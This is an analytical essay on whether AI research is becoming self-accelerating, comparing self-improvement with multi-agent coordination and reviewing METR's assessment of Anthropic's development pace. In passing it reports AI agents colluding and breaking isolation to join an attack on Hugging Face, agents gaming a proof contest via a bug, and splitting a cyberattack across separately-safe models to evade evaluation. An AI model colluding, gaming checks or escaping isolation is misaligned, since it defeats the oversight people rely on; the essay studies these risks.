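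Language and writing fit the argument well, but primates, Evans and colleagues' other example, fit it less well. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work linking primate intelligence to the size of social groups, but Dunbar's hypothesis is about the size of the neocortex, so individual brains changed too. Historical examples also can't rule out self-improvement as a route, because no earlier species could redesign its own brain. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems have fast, detailed access to their own designs, and that this kind of improvement could therefore matter much more for AI than it did for people.

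Evans and colleagues also point to experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their reasoning resembles a debate between different perspectives that question and check each other, though nobody trained the models to do this. The researchers encouraged and amplified the debate, and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. This is evidence that good reasoning has a social structure, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence requires many agents, because the debate takes place entirely inside one model. An ordinary test of that model would also pick up the benefit.

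### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents also bring dangers of their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) excludes any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with one system. It sorts the other failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Each learned a sound rule for letting emergency vehicles through, but one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

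Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a result where at least one of them could have done better without any of the others doing worse. Hammond and colleagues cite a test by Piatti and others in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in some markets with only two competitors. The algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, which suggests that collusion doesn't require much intelligence. Collusion is a particular problem for AI research because many safety methods use one AI system to check another, which doesn't work if the two cooperate.

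Better models should miscoordinate less, since they communicate and predict each other better. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing their own interests or cooperating secretly.

Hammond and colleagues separately discuss emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony, for instance, can build a mound that no single termite could. This risk is the closest to the argument for group agency, and it has the least evidence. In February 2025 they knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk, and they called their discussion quite speculative.

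There is now more evidence that groups of agents cooperate in ways nobody intended. METR's August 2026 investigation covered an OpenAI cyber evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. This looks like large-scale collusion, but we can't tell from those numbers whether the group could do anything that a single agent couldn't have done with more time.

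Groups of agents may also police themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and others in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. The researchers think that power could have contained the problem.

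### Why testing one model can miss the danger

Suppose a harmful task has four steps, and four agents can each do a different one. Each agent succeeds at its own step 90% of the time and always fails at the other three. An evaluator who gives the whole task to each agent separately will record four scores of zero. If the agents work together, they succeed $0.9^4$ of the time, or about 66%. Hammond and colleagues cite work on this problem by Jones and others, who studied combining models that evaluators had judged safe separately, for example by dividing a cyberattack into steps and giving them to different models.

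The attack does the same damage whether the group's ability is emergent or just the sum of its members' abilities.

A group can also become more capable after every model in it has passed its tests. Connecting the same agents to a better coordinator may let the group do something new without changing any model's own score. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can test the whole group, because the companies might have to share commercially sensitive systems to do so. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help the companies coordinate.

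Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network itself by tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They admit that a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, in which case monitors would need to follow trends as well as set thresholds.

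This gap in testing is most serious in open markets. A company that automates its own research, by contrast, chooses the agents, the coordinator and the tools, so it can test them together. For such a company, the argument supports testing the whole system but not a separate threshold for coordination.

### The reply that a group gains only once

People who think self-improvement is special can accept all this and still see an important difference. If a group's members never improve and its computing budget is fixed, organising them well produces a gain but doesn't make the next gain any easier. Adding members leaves less computing power for each, and they have to spend more of it communicating. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this limit for one-off scaling at a fixed budget.

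A simple formula shows how communication can use up the gain. Let $n$ be the number of agents, and suppose each spends a fraction $c$ of its time communicating with each of the others. Measured in the output of one agent working alone, the group produces

$$W(n) = n\,[1 - c(n-1)]$$

If $c$ is 1%, output peaks at about 50 agents, which together do the work of 25.5. With 101 agents, communication takes up all their time, so output falls to zero. Faster communication raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If $c$ is 0.01%, output peaks at about 5,000 agents, which do the work of roughly 2,500. These values are illustrative, and the formula counts only the amount of work, not new kinds of ability.

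The weakest part of the reply is its assumption of a fixed budget. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if individual models stopped improving at about human level while computing power kept growing. By their estimates, better chips and higher spending alone multiply the available computing power by $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$ a year. After five years at that rate, developers could run about 740 times as many copies of the same agent, even without better algorithms. They might not be able to keep increasing spending that quickly, but growth in the number of agents wouldn't depend on self-improvement.

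Adding agents would still increase communication overhead if every agent had to talk to every other, but developers can change how agents are organised as well as how many there are. In the example with $c$ at 1%, one group of 100 agents does the work of a single agent, while two separate groups of 50 together do the work of 51. This gain is available only for tasks that can be split between the groups, but it means that the same set of agents can gain more than once from being reorganised. Evans and colleagues also describe a history of repeated reorganisation, in which language, writing and bureaucracy each added to what came before.

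The reply is correct that none of this growth is self-amplifying, unless the group uses what it saves to improve further, which DeepMind treats as a form of self-improvement. But a capability threshold is meant to warn of a dangerous level of ability, and a group could reach that level in a single step. A group of agents that can carry out a cyberattack none of its members could manage alone is dangerous even if it never improves again.

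## The case that the two cannot be separated

Ranking self-improvement above coordination, or alongside it, requires telling them apart, which is hard in a working AI laboratory. The whole organisation of people and machines gets better at building AI, partly by changing how its members work together. Self-improvement and coordination may therefore be parts of a single process. The accounts that best support this view describe how AI improves rather than how to regulate it, but they cast doubt on the distinction.

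### Improvement spread over many tools and people

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that recursive improvement has already begun, spread across thousands of tools that each make some part of AI research easier. He rejects what he calls the legacy view, in which a single AI system modifies itself until it is superintelligent.

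His opening example is Theano, a programming library that isn't itself AI. Training a neural network requires calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for every new family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Theano automated the calculus, which let far more people build neural networks. Today's tools automate other steps, such as choosing a model's settings or writing the low-level code that makes it run quickly on a chip. Many of these tools are AI systems themselves, so the research they speed up produces better versions of them, with people connecting the steps.

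Drexler points out that coordinating AI tools is also a task, so AI can gradually take it over too. No single tool has to be general, because general ability can come from combining them. If he is right, coordination is part of AI research, and nobody can automate all of the research without automating coordination.

Credit for a speed-up is also hard to divide. Drexler expects that removing one bottleneck would bring only a small gain, while removing all of them would bring a revolution. Suppose a research project's time is split evenly between coding and experiments. Making either one ten times faster makes the project only 1.8 times faster. Doing both makes it ten times faster, so most of that gain can't be credited to either improvement alone.

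Anthropic's laboratory looks more like Drexler's picture than like Good's single machine. The company published figures on its agents in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. People are still involved, since Claude leads only about a quarter of the research and does none of it fully autonomously. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention now limits what the company gets out of its agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff build tools to keep track of it.

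But the 30,000 figure counts agents that were running, whether or not they were working together. Many of them could have been helping different people with unrelated jobs. Drexler's account is also very broad. Machine tools have helped people make better machine tools for two centuries, and if every such loop counts as recursive improvement, the term no longer describes anything specific to AI.

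### Designs, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues include cooperation in recursive self-improvement itself. They describe three mechanisms, each with a counterpart in human evolution.

In genetic improvement, AI produces better designs for its successors, such as better code or better plans for the chips they run on. Like genes, these designs affect how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power.

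Memetic improvement works through data, as human culture does. An AI system produces something that saves later systems effort, such as a proof, a piece of software or a page of notes. Developers can train the next model on it, or an existing model can look it up. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go in this way, without any change to its design. It searched ahead for better moves than its network suggested, trained the network on the results, and searched again with the improved network.

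Cooperative improvement works through division of labour. Agents that specialise can do the same work with fewer resources, and the group can use the savings to support more agents and specialities that weren't worthwhile before. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who, even with every earlier scientific text available, couldn't have derived general relativity if he'd had to farm or hunt for his food.

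Reinvestment distinguishes this from enlarging a group once on a fixed budget. Suppose, for illustration, that specialisation lets a group do its work with 20% less computing power. On the same budget it can now do 25% more work, and if nothing else changes, the gain ends there. If the group instead uses the savings to run more agents, and the new specialities save another 20% each round, it does about three times its original work after five rounds. But if each round saves only half as much as the one before, the group never does more than about 1.54 times its original work. Reinvestment therefore doesn't guarantee lasting growth, which depends on how much each gain adds to the next.

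Genewein and colleagues say that groups of agents today often gain efficiency by working in parallel rather than by specialising. Ten agents working for an hour finish sooner than one agent working for ten hours, but they use about the same computing power, so none is saved to reinvest. They think there are arguments both ways about whether cooperative improvement will be important for AI, and the answer is unclear. Cooperative improvement is the mechanism that ties self-improvement most directly to coordination, but there is little evidence for it so far.

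The data mechanism links self-improvement and coordination in a more ordinary way. The agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments, for example, shared a file of past results. A file like this helps agents working at the same time coordinate, and an agent that starts a month later inherits it as an improvement.

### Two laboratories that amplify only together

Burtsev gives the argument a mathematical form by extending his reproduction number, $R_{AI}$, from one developer to several. As before, improvements amplify when the number is above 1. He writes one equation for each developer:

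$$\frac{d\xi_i}{dt} = -v_i\sigma_i\,\xi_i(t) + v_i\sum_j g_{ij}\,\xi_j(t-\tau_{ij})$$

Here $\xi_i$, $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the extra ability, speed and hardening from his single-developer equation, now for developer $i$. The gain $g_{ii}$ comes from developer $i$'s own improvements, and $g_{ij}$ comes from developer $j$'s, which arrive after a delay $\tau_{ij}$. Dividing each gain by the receiving developer's $\sigma_i$ gives a matrix of reproduction numbers, $K_{ij} = g_{ij}/\sigma_i$. The combined reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, this is the factor by which extra ability in the network multiplies per cycle, once its distribution among the developers has settled.

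Take two laboratories, A and B. Each has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both laboratories begin with one unit of extra ability, after one cycle each has 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. The combined reproduction number is therefore 1.1, so together the laboratories amplify the extra ability, although neither does alone. The table shows what happens if only A begins with the extra unit.

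| Cycle | A, without B | A, with B | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

A's improvement has almost disappeared after ten cycles when A is on its own, but with B it shrinks at first and then grows, because some of what B learned comes back to A. Counting in whole cycles simplifies Burtsev's equation, which uses continuous time, but the dividing line is still 1. Burtsev proves this threshold for a network without delays.

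The combined number rises above 0.7 only if A and B each learn from the other. If the transfers are $b$ in one direction and $c$ in the other, the combined number is $0.7 + \sqrt{bc}$. If A learns nothing from B, one of the transfers is zero and the combined number stays at 0.7, however much B learns from A.

Burtsev's simulations suggest how much sharing could matter. In one scenario, closed laboratories share little and the leader has a reproduction number of exactly 1. In another, developers share a lot, but each has a reproduction number below 1. These open developers put in 20% less research effort and wait longer for improvements to feed back (0.5 years instead of 0.3), but they get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. In a third scenario, competing blocs put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories. They reach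 human-level AI first, after about 9 years, but need another 4.4 to reach superintelligence. Burtsev chose all these settings for illustration, so the ordering is more informative than the dates.

This is good evidence that self-amplification can belong to a network rather than to any one member, but weaker evidence about coordination. Burtsev's developers learn from each other by watching competitors, reusing software and hiring from the same pool. They don't have to divide a task or combine their results, so two laboratories could amplify together even while competing.

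### From laboratories to agents

The actors in Burtsev's network are research organisations or, in the third scenario, international blocs. Applying his result to the agents inside one laboratory is an extension, and it fits some laboratories better than others.

It fits best where a laboratory contains separate loops. One team of agents might write faster code for the chips while another prepares training data. Faster code lets the data team test more ideas, and better data produces a model better at writing code. Each loop might be unable to sustain itself alone, but together they could, as laboratories A and B do.

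Often, though, all the agents run on the same model. An improvement found by any of them goes into one successor, which all of them then use. A single reproduction number for the laboratory, $R_{AI}$, then describes the whole loop, and there are no separate numbers to combine.

Burtsev's matrix also has no negative entries, so in the model an exchange between two actors can never do harm. This simplification is reasonable for laboratories that read each other's papers, but less so for agents that share a workspace, where one agent's edit can break another's, as happened with Shen and colleagues' specialist agents.

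### What still separates them

Self-improvement and coordination would still be separate properties even if every laboratory that improves its own AI also coordinated many agents. Almost every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but doctors test them separately because one can fail while the other works. Self-improvement and coordination also don't always occur together. Karpathy's autoresearch needed only one agent, and the four agents of FARS produced papers without improving any model.

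Self-improvement differs from coordination in that its output changes the next system's research ability. Two companies could each run 30,000 identical agents, coordinated in the same way and working on the same experiments. If one used its results to build better research agents and the other deleted its results, only the first would be improving its ability to do AI research.

This test is stricter than asking whether the output enters a later model. Karpathy applied his agent's edits to a larger nanochat model, but nanochat can't do research, and the agent that found the edits was no better at research afterwards. The edits would pass the stricter test only if someone used them to build a more capable research agent, or to lower the cost of building one.

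The two are harder to separate when an agent's output is itself a better way to coordinate. Suppose an agent writes a program for assigning research tasks that lets the same agents complete the same research at half the cost. Burtsev measures research ability by how little it costs a system to complete a fixed set of tasks, so this would count as a gain in ability. Doubling the number of agents would not, because each task would cost as much as before. If a company used the program only for travel bookings, it would be just as good an example of coordination but would have no effect on AI research.

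Some coordination is self-improvement, and a threshold for self-improvement should cover it without covering every group of agents. The view that the two are inseparable is right that tests should cover how agents are organised as well as the model they run on. If a company checks only each new model, it will miss gains from reorganising the agents it already has. It could catch those gains by testing the old and new arrangements with the same model, research tasks and budget.

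A test like that would show that research ability had risen, but not whether the agents' own output caused the rise. The company would also have to trace which changes came from agents and which from people, and that gets harder when staff can't read everything the agents produce.

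## The case that there is no threshold to cross

A threshold makes most sense if crossing it changes something, and some researchers think nothing will change. They expect AI to take over AI research piece by piece, with the remaining work always limiting the overall pace. In their view, progress may be fast but will never become a different kind of process.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation considers the automation of AI research probably the most important thing happening in the field, but he doubts it will arrive as one recognisable event and thinks that in some sense it has already begun. He compares the public to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The people in the cars can tell the difference, but to the bystander both are just very fast.

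Ball's point is about what people will notice. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, goes further in a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures. He argues that people wrongly treat several separate steps as if each followed from the one before. Handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and automating every task isn't the same as automating the whole process. Even a fully automated process might not speed up progress, and faster progress might not lead to further acceleration.

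### Experiments need computing power and time

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will improve itself with so much friction that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He expects the final bottlenecks to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take, however many agents a company has.

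Karpathy's autoresearch shows how experiment time limits the pace of automated research. It runs twelve experiments an hour, so if a thousand agents shared it, each could run one every 83 hours, and thinking faster would only lengthen the queue. More chips would let more experiments run at once, but an agent that needs one result to choose its next experiment would still have to wait for that result.

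Waiting is a particular problem for forecasts of hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad. Suppose AI ability takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years, but the seventh would have to happen in less than six days and the tenth in about 17 hours. If each doubling needed even one week-long training run, the pattern would break at the seventh, though growth could still be very fast until then.

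One reply is that better researchers may need fewer experiments. The search for good training settings has already become more efficient in this way. The simplest method tries every combination on a grid. Newer methods use earlier results to choose the next trial, or test ideas with little computation before a full run. Drexler reports in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that they often reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten or more. Karpathy's agent kept only 20 of its 700 experiments, so a perfect judge of ideas would have needed to run only those 20. Doubling the agent's success rate would have helped as much as doubling its number of chips.

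That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but not an unlimited amount. Once almost every experiment succeeds, further progress has to come from bigger ideas, and the developer still has to train the final model.

### Easy findings run out

Lambert also borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He pointed to the number of patents per thousand people, which by his account peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, so this is weak evidence. Lambert gives a better example from his own field. He says that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else.

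Ball describes a similar pattern in reliability. By his rough account, ten times more computing power might take a model from 90% to 99% reliable, and another tenfold increase might take it to 99.9%.

Optimists answer that there are still plenty of easy improvements. Ball cites a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that individual laboratories make their use of computing power about four times more efficient each year, with people driving the research. The threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate has held for about a decade and comes mostly from many small changes. This shows that the easy findings haven't run out. But the field also had far more researchers, money and chips at the end of that decade than at the start. If steady progress required that growth, research may well have been getting harder all along. Measuring how much harder would require estimating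 what the same effort would have achieved in each year.

Even a large rise in research output might not speed up progress much. Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. He thinks it is probably too early to know whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

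### Progress needs a way to tell what is better

Karpathy could leave his agent running overnight because it could use a single number to decide which changes to keep. Much of AI research has no such number. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that AI remains much better at tasks with checkable answers. If a company announced that its AI had built a successor, this might mean only that a model had suggested many small changes and an automatic test had selected the best, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other extreme, it might mean that the AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI.

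He thinks the first kind of self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure. Creativity is much harder to measure because we have no clear test for it, even in people. He also expects evaluation to take a growing share of human work. Each new ability needs testing in law, journalism and every other field where people might use it, and he doesn't think that work scales. Lambert adds that even a good score can mislead. A model can predict text more accurately without being more useful, and the best researchers have to balance many goals at once.

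Mathematics and programming are important exceptions. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking an answer in these fields is often easier than finding it. A model can invent huge numbers of problems, keep the ones whose answers pass the check, and use them to train its successor. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI research will be among the first work to benefit, because so much of it is programming. The lack of good measures may therefore make progress uneven without preventing it. Uneven progress could still be dangerous, since it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

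Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He draws on a recent technical paper, which says that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment. Each signal replaces judgment about one thing. Karpathy's score could be used to pick the better of two training scripts, but not to pick the next research question. The loop therefore improves one automated step, and the quality of the signal limits how far that step can improve.

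Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas. He cites a test in which agents left alone with unpublished research questions kept going after their approach had failed.

Genewein and colleagues take "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. No single program has to redesign itself, and the loop can run through a whole company, including its staff. This answers Salvaggio's question about the self but not his worry about convergence. If people supply most of the new ideas, removing them could weaken the loop.

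### The remaining work sets the speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the project is ten times faster, the most that Amdahl's law allows. In general, if AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work automated | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instantaneous |
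|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan applies this kind of reasoning to software. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone understands and will take responsibility for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the total, so making it instantaneous would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. He thinks the other two parts may also be growing as code becomes easier to produce. If they took 50% longer, the entire gain would disappear.

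In his September note, he says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI research to follow the same course, without a sudden change as the automated share nears 100%.

Managing the agents also takes time. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40. Hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

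The table also supports an argument against the gradual view. Going from 50% to 90% automation raises the maximum speed from 2 to 10 times the original, but going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100 times. Automating the last tasks makes the biggest difference, so if automation reached 100%, speed could increase dramatically near the end.

Narayanan's prediction depends on some human work remaining even when AI can do every task. He thinks people will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. In his reading, even Anthropic's measure of fully autonomous work, which is still at zero, covers single tasks and not the building of a successor. He could be right, but the formula shows only how much depends on this human work, not whether it will last.

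Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, because companies are unlikely to hand over such decisions completely to AI. That bottleneck would last only as long as companies chose to keep it.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are best known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as important in the way electricity was. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a different kind of factory, with power wherever a machine needed it, and to change training, hiring and labour law to suit.

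In their 2025 guide to the essay AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system that improves its own design still can't remove limits outside it. A new medicine, for example, may need 10–15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients. They therefore don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They recommend that governments concentrate on how people deploy AI, because they believe its benefits and risks arise during deployment.

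The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, rejects this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that today's judgments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Such models might find ways around some limits, for example by designing drugs that need fewer failed trials, but they couldn't finish a ten-year study of side effects in one year.

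Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument is also mainly about how quickly AI changes the world, not whether research inside a company can become self-accelerating. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't slow down a training run. Some risks also arise before deployment. Bodkin and colleagues noted that recent incidents involved models that no company had released.

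### A gradual process can still pass a critical value

Lambert lists three conditions for a runaway loop: AI must keep producing better AI, each generation must bring larger gains than the last, and friction must not build up. He thinks friction will stop the loop. But a loop can grow despite a lot of friction if enough of each gain survives. Burtsev's reproduction number, $R_{AI}$, measures this balance between gains and friction, and it can rise smoothly from below 1 to above 1.

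If one unit of improvement leads to $R$ more units in the next development cycle, and $R$ stays the same and below 1, the total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

At $R = 0.2$, the total is 1.25 units, so feedback adds a quarter to the original gain. The total is 2 units at $R = 0.5$ and 10 at $R = 0.9$. At $R = 1$, it has no limit unless rising difficulty pushes $R$ back down. The company's daily work doesn't have to change suddenly for this to happen.

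Even a sceptic can accept that there is a critical value. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works like $R$, today's value would be between 0.1 and 0.2. His disagreement with people who expect an explosion is therefore about how far away the critical value is. He stresses that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

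The gradualists are still right that people waiting for a sudden jump could miss the point when $R$ crosses the critical value. At $R = 1.05$, extra ability takes about 14 cycles to double, which would be seven years if each cycle lasted six months.

### Rules may need a line even if nature has none

A rule could set a limit on automating AI research even if the automation is gradual, just as the law sets an alcohol limit for drivers even though impairment is gradual. Narayanan himself suggests that the limit might be the point where AI development becomes a fully closed loop. He thinks people can stay in control without approving every task, as long as they have enough opportunities to oversee the process and keep investing in understanding it, but they could lose that control in a fully closed loop. He considers such a loop a more important and practical target for regulation than training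 compute, superintelligence, or a given level of harm. He also welcomes an OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

Ball also supports targeted policy, whether automation only speeds up AI research or changes it fundamentally. So people can doubt that there will be an explosion, or that anyone will notice when automation arrives, and still want rules for automated AI research.

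Many researchers doubt that anyone can define an effective threshold. A company could keep one person to approve results that nobody understands, and claim that its research wasn't fully automated. Waiting for full automation would also mean acting late. In the ten-times example, a company that went from automating 90% of its research to 99% could become up to ten times faster again while people still did some of the work.

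## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

AI research could be getting faster for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as more staff or more chips. Even if AI is the cause, the gain could be a one-time increase rather than the start of a self-sustaining process. The best evidence so far comes from one company, Anthropic, whose internal data METR staff examined from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI.

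METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training efficiency, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied on the same access, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

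### How much faster

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also reflects doubts about the index itself. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and the team had disagreements. METR had also considered a large speed-up unlikely, because improvements tend to get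 harder to find and progress depends so much on computing power.

Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Someone looking only at released models could see a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from roughly 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

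The result also depends on what counts as normal speed. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look bigger. Part of the doubling may be Anthropic catching up with other leading laboratories. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year in the early period and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the other laboratories had been gaining 13 points a year in the early period, 19 points would be only about 1.5 times their pace, so a comparison that includes other companies' models could give a lower figure.

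### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but that alone can't explain why scores would start rising faster. On an index like this one, multiplying computing power by the same factor each year adds about the same number of points each year. Computing power would make scores rise faster only if its own growth sped up, and METR is confident that it didn't.

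According to figures collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year across the industry, while algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. If both contribute to ability in the same way, computing power would have to grow roughly 60-fold a year to double the pace of improvement by itself.

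A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could also speed up progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that any of these may have started the acceleration, but that METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2.

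A rival explanation, that progress sped up because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, predates METR's assessment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, discusses a different measure of progress, based on how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a person. This length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%, so the boost has to end.

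METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic's scores were still rising quickly a year later. The slowdown could still come in 2027, in which case the 80% figure will look too high.

The most dramatic evidence, which is also the weakest, comes from informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

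Even if the staff are right, a 12-fold gain on some tasks needn't make the whole company 12 times faster. By Amdahl's law, doing 55% of the work 12 times faster only doubles the overall speed. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. They are also consistent with many other figures, depending on how much of the work AI helps with. Staff told METR that the help comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working on its own.

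### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could say only that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and some of them did. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

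Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence for it. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what is behind the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, though he says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is helping.

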